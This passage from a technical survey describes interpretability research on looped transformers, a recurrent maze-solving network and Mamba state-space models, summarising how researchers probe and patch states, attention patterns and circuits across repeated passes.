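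The extension kernels do the same job on every square and at every tick, so a single change to them can be useful everywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues made the kernels 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a 40 × 40 level. They had to replace the final layers with a small probe because those layers fit only the original board size. This is the rolled treatment of a shared weight, in which one change applies to all steps.

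Some functions, however, have no dedicated part. The network tends to choose the shorter of two routes even though no channel measures length, because the shorter route connects first and suppresses the other. The detailed analysis covers only one network, although four others trained from different starting weights had similar channels and kernels.

### What a repeated transformer block does on each pass

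A looped block might perform the same function on every pass, or different functions as its input changes. Researchers' conclusions depend partly on whether they measure the block's attention or its progress through a task.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on 256 school mathematics problems. They measured the distance between the attention patterns of every pair of layers across all passes through the repeated block. Each layer's pattern was closest to its own pattern on other passes, so the layers keep distinct roles and perform them in the same order on each pass. In Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one pass through the block resembles a complete run through an ordinary Llama model.

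In the other three models, the state after each layer also settled at a fixed point of its own. Ouro's state kept drifting, and when the researchers ran it for more passes than it had trained with, its layers' roles drifted too. To test the connection, they trained small models in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the state carries over. Leaving out the nonlinear part, the update is

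$$x_{t+1}=\rho x_t+e$$

where e comes from the input. If e is 1 and the state starts at 0, a ρ of 0.25 gives 1, 1.25 and 1.31, and the state settles near 1.33. A ρ of 1 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. After training with at most 16 passes, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept its sequence of roles for 128 passes, while the one with ρ = 1 did not.

Repetition is less informative once the state has settled, because the same weights with the same input must give the same result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, show that this also undermines the obvious test of skipping a pass. They trained 64 small looped transformers, only some of which could handle inputs much longer than those in training. In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong, because the models had finished the useful work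 before the passes that such tests examine.

Studies disagree somewhat on whether a single attention head keeps the same role on every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compares how much each head's attention pattern changes between passes with how much the patterns differ between heads. A ratio near 0 means a fixed role, and by this measure no model tested had heads that switched roles. However, the test covers only the last layer of the block, and the paper cites a study of looped vision transformers that found the opposite. *SpiralFormer* (2026) reports that changes between passes are concentrated in certain heads, which an average over all heads could hide. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes one such head in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. After researchers added a small set of trained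 weights, the head attended further back along a chain of references on later passes. The share of its attention that went beyond the nearest link rose from 0.01 on the first pass to 0.74 on the seventh.

Tracking a network's progress on a task is more informative, provided the intermediate answers are known. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, each input in a sequence is a rearrangement of four items, and the network has to output the combined rearrangement so far at every position. The trained networks solved the positions in order, at a fixed number per pass that matched what their training required. Networks with as many passes as positions solved 1.00 positions per pass, and networks with a quarter as many passes solved 4.00. Replacing the state at one position damaged the results only at that position and later ones, which is consistent with this account.

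Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a ring of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, and the network has to report the node a given number of hops from a starting node. They trained probes to read each intermediate node after every layer. For eight hops, most of the successful networks behaved as follows:

| Layers in the block | Passes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
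| 2 | 16 | About one hop per pass, finished by pass 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About two passes for the first hop, sometimes two hops in one pass later |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops in a single pass |

A 32-layer transformer without shared weights solved the task differently. On four-hop questions, probes detected nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers, then detected all four nodes between layers 26 and 30. Looping therefore encourages step-by-step computation, though each pass through the loop need not correspond to exactly one step.

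Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the network uses the intermediate node by copying in the state from a run with a different starting node. The network then finished the other run's walk. In two of three networks this worked every time when they copied the state after the second pass, but in the third it didn't work every time until the sixth. Copying a state from a prompt with different links was much less successful. Only one of five networks continued from the copied node along the receiving prompt's links, so a state from one prompt doesn't always work in another.

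Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained a two-layer block to take eight hops in six passes, froze it, then trained a linear map to adjust the state before one extra pass. The map treats each token separately, so it can't look up a link by itself. With one map, the extra pass moved one hop in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With another map, it moved two hops in 98.2% of cases. The same weights can therefore move one hop or two, depending on the state that enters the block.

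Wu and colleagues traced much of this control to attention. In three networks chosen because both speeds appeared in their ordinary runs, they copied the second layer's attention pattern from a two-hop run into a one-hop run without changing the retrieved content. This raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In a version of Ouro fine-tuned to track a letter through a series of handovers, a similar swap of the attention patterns of 16 heads on the fourth pass raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256.

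A trained map might create a new computation instead of selecting an existing one, which is also a concern with trained masks and rule inputs. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of ten-node networks that differed only in whether training rewarded each hop or just the final answer. Maps could make the networks rewarded for each hop move one hop every time, but two hops in only 13.2% of cases, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Maps could make the networks rewarded only for the final answer move one hop in 66.5% of cases and two hops in 50.5%. What a map can do therefore depends on what the block has learned. Control also fades with repeated use. Accuracy fell to 10.1% when the researchers mixed one-hop and two-hop maps over eight extra passes.

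These results come from small puzzles and one fine-tuned model, and ordinary language models show less sign of orderly steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave Huginn sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and converted its state into words after every layer. When the conversion used only the model's output table, the first three of the four looped layers usually gave numbers and the fourth gave unrelated words. When the state first went through the model's closing layers, the fourth gave numbers and the first two did not. If Huginn worked through a sum in order, the intermediate result should become prominent before the final one, but this did not happen in 67 problems that it answered correctly.

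Sesodia and colleagues suggest that trained probes might have found more. They also note that Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, which did less to push it toward a fixed number of steps per pass. The model's weak arithmetic may also matter, since it got only 19% of these problems right.

In looped transformers, researchers have mostly isolated states and attention patterns on a particular pass. Isolating weights is harder because a layer and head number no longer identifies one step of the computation, as Zhang and colleagues note, and editing a weight changes every pass. The layers also aren't interchangeable. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer hurt a fully looped model considerably more than the other models on two tasks. Giving the model separate first and last layers and looping only the middle made it more robust.

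### Circuits in state-space models

One entry of Mamba's running state follows the update

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t h_t$$

where the model computes a, b and c from the current input. Suppose b is always 1, a is always 0.5, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The state is then 4, 4 and 3. The final 3 is made up of 1 from each input, since the first has halved twice and the second once. If the second token sets a to 0, the first input disappears and the final state is 2.

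The state's entries don't feed into one another within a layer, so the state splits exactly, as in the block-diagonal networks described earlier. In both cases, the split holds only within a layer.

Methods for analyzing transformers often rely on attention, which keeps a separate record of each earlier token. A researcher can therefore block what one token sends to another without blocking the rest. In the example above, however, replacing the final state replaces the contributions of all three tokens. To remove only the first token's contribution, a researcher has to calculate it and subtract it. *Towards Universality* describes earlier work that recovers something like attention from Mamba's weights. This is possible because, in the equation, the first input reaches the third output with a strength of c₃a₃a₂b₁, which acts like an attention weight.

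*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tested whether circuit methods also work on Mamba, using the task of naming the person who receives an object in a sentence. It mainly used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if the signal along one connection came from a different sentence. The researchers adapted it to score each token position separately. This matters in Mamba because the same connection can carry a name at one position and nothing relevant at the next. They found a circuit for the task and call the result initial evidence that such tools work well on Mamba. The paper also cites work in which probes and methods for steering a model's activity worked on Mamba.

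A circuit is the set of components involved in a task, and those components need not form a module. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports activation-patching results suggesting that computation in Mamba is distributed rather than modular. It also compares Mamba's circuits with a transformer's and reports a similarity of 0.78 in activity but only 0.23 in function. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that a transformer's modules have counterparts in Mamba.

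There is much less evidence about how a part's role changes from token to token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, says that work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace causes from one state update to the next.
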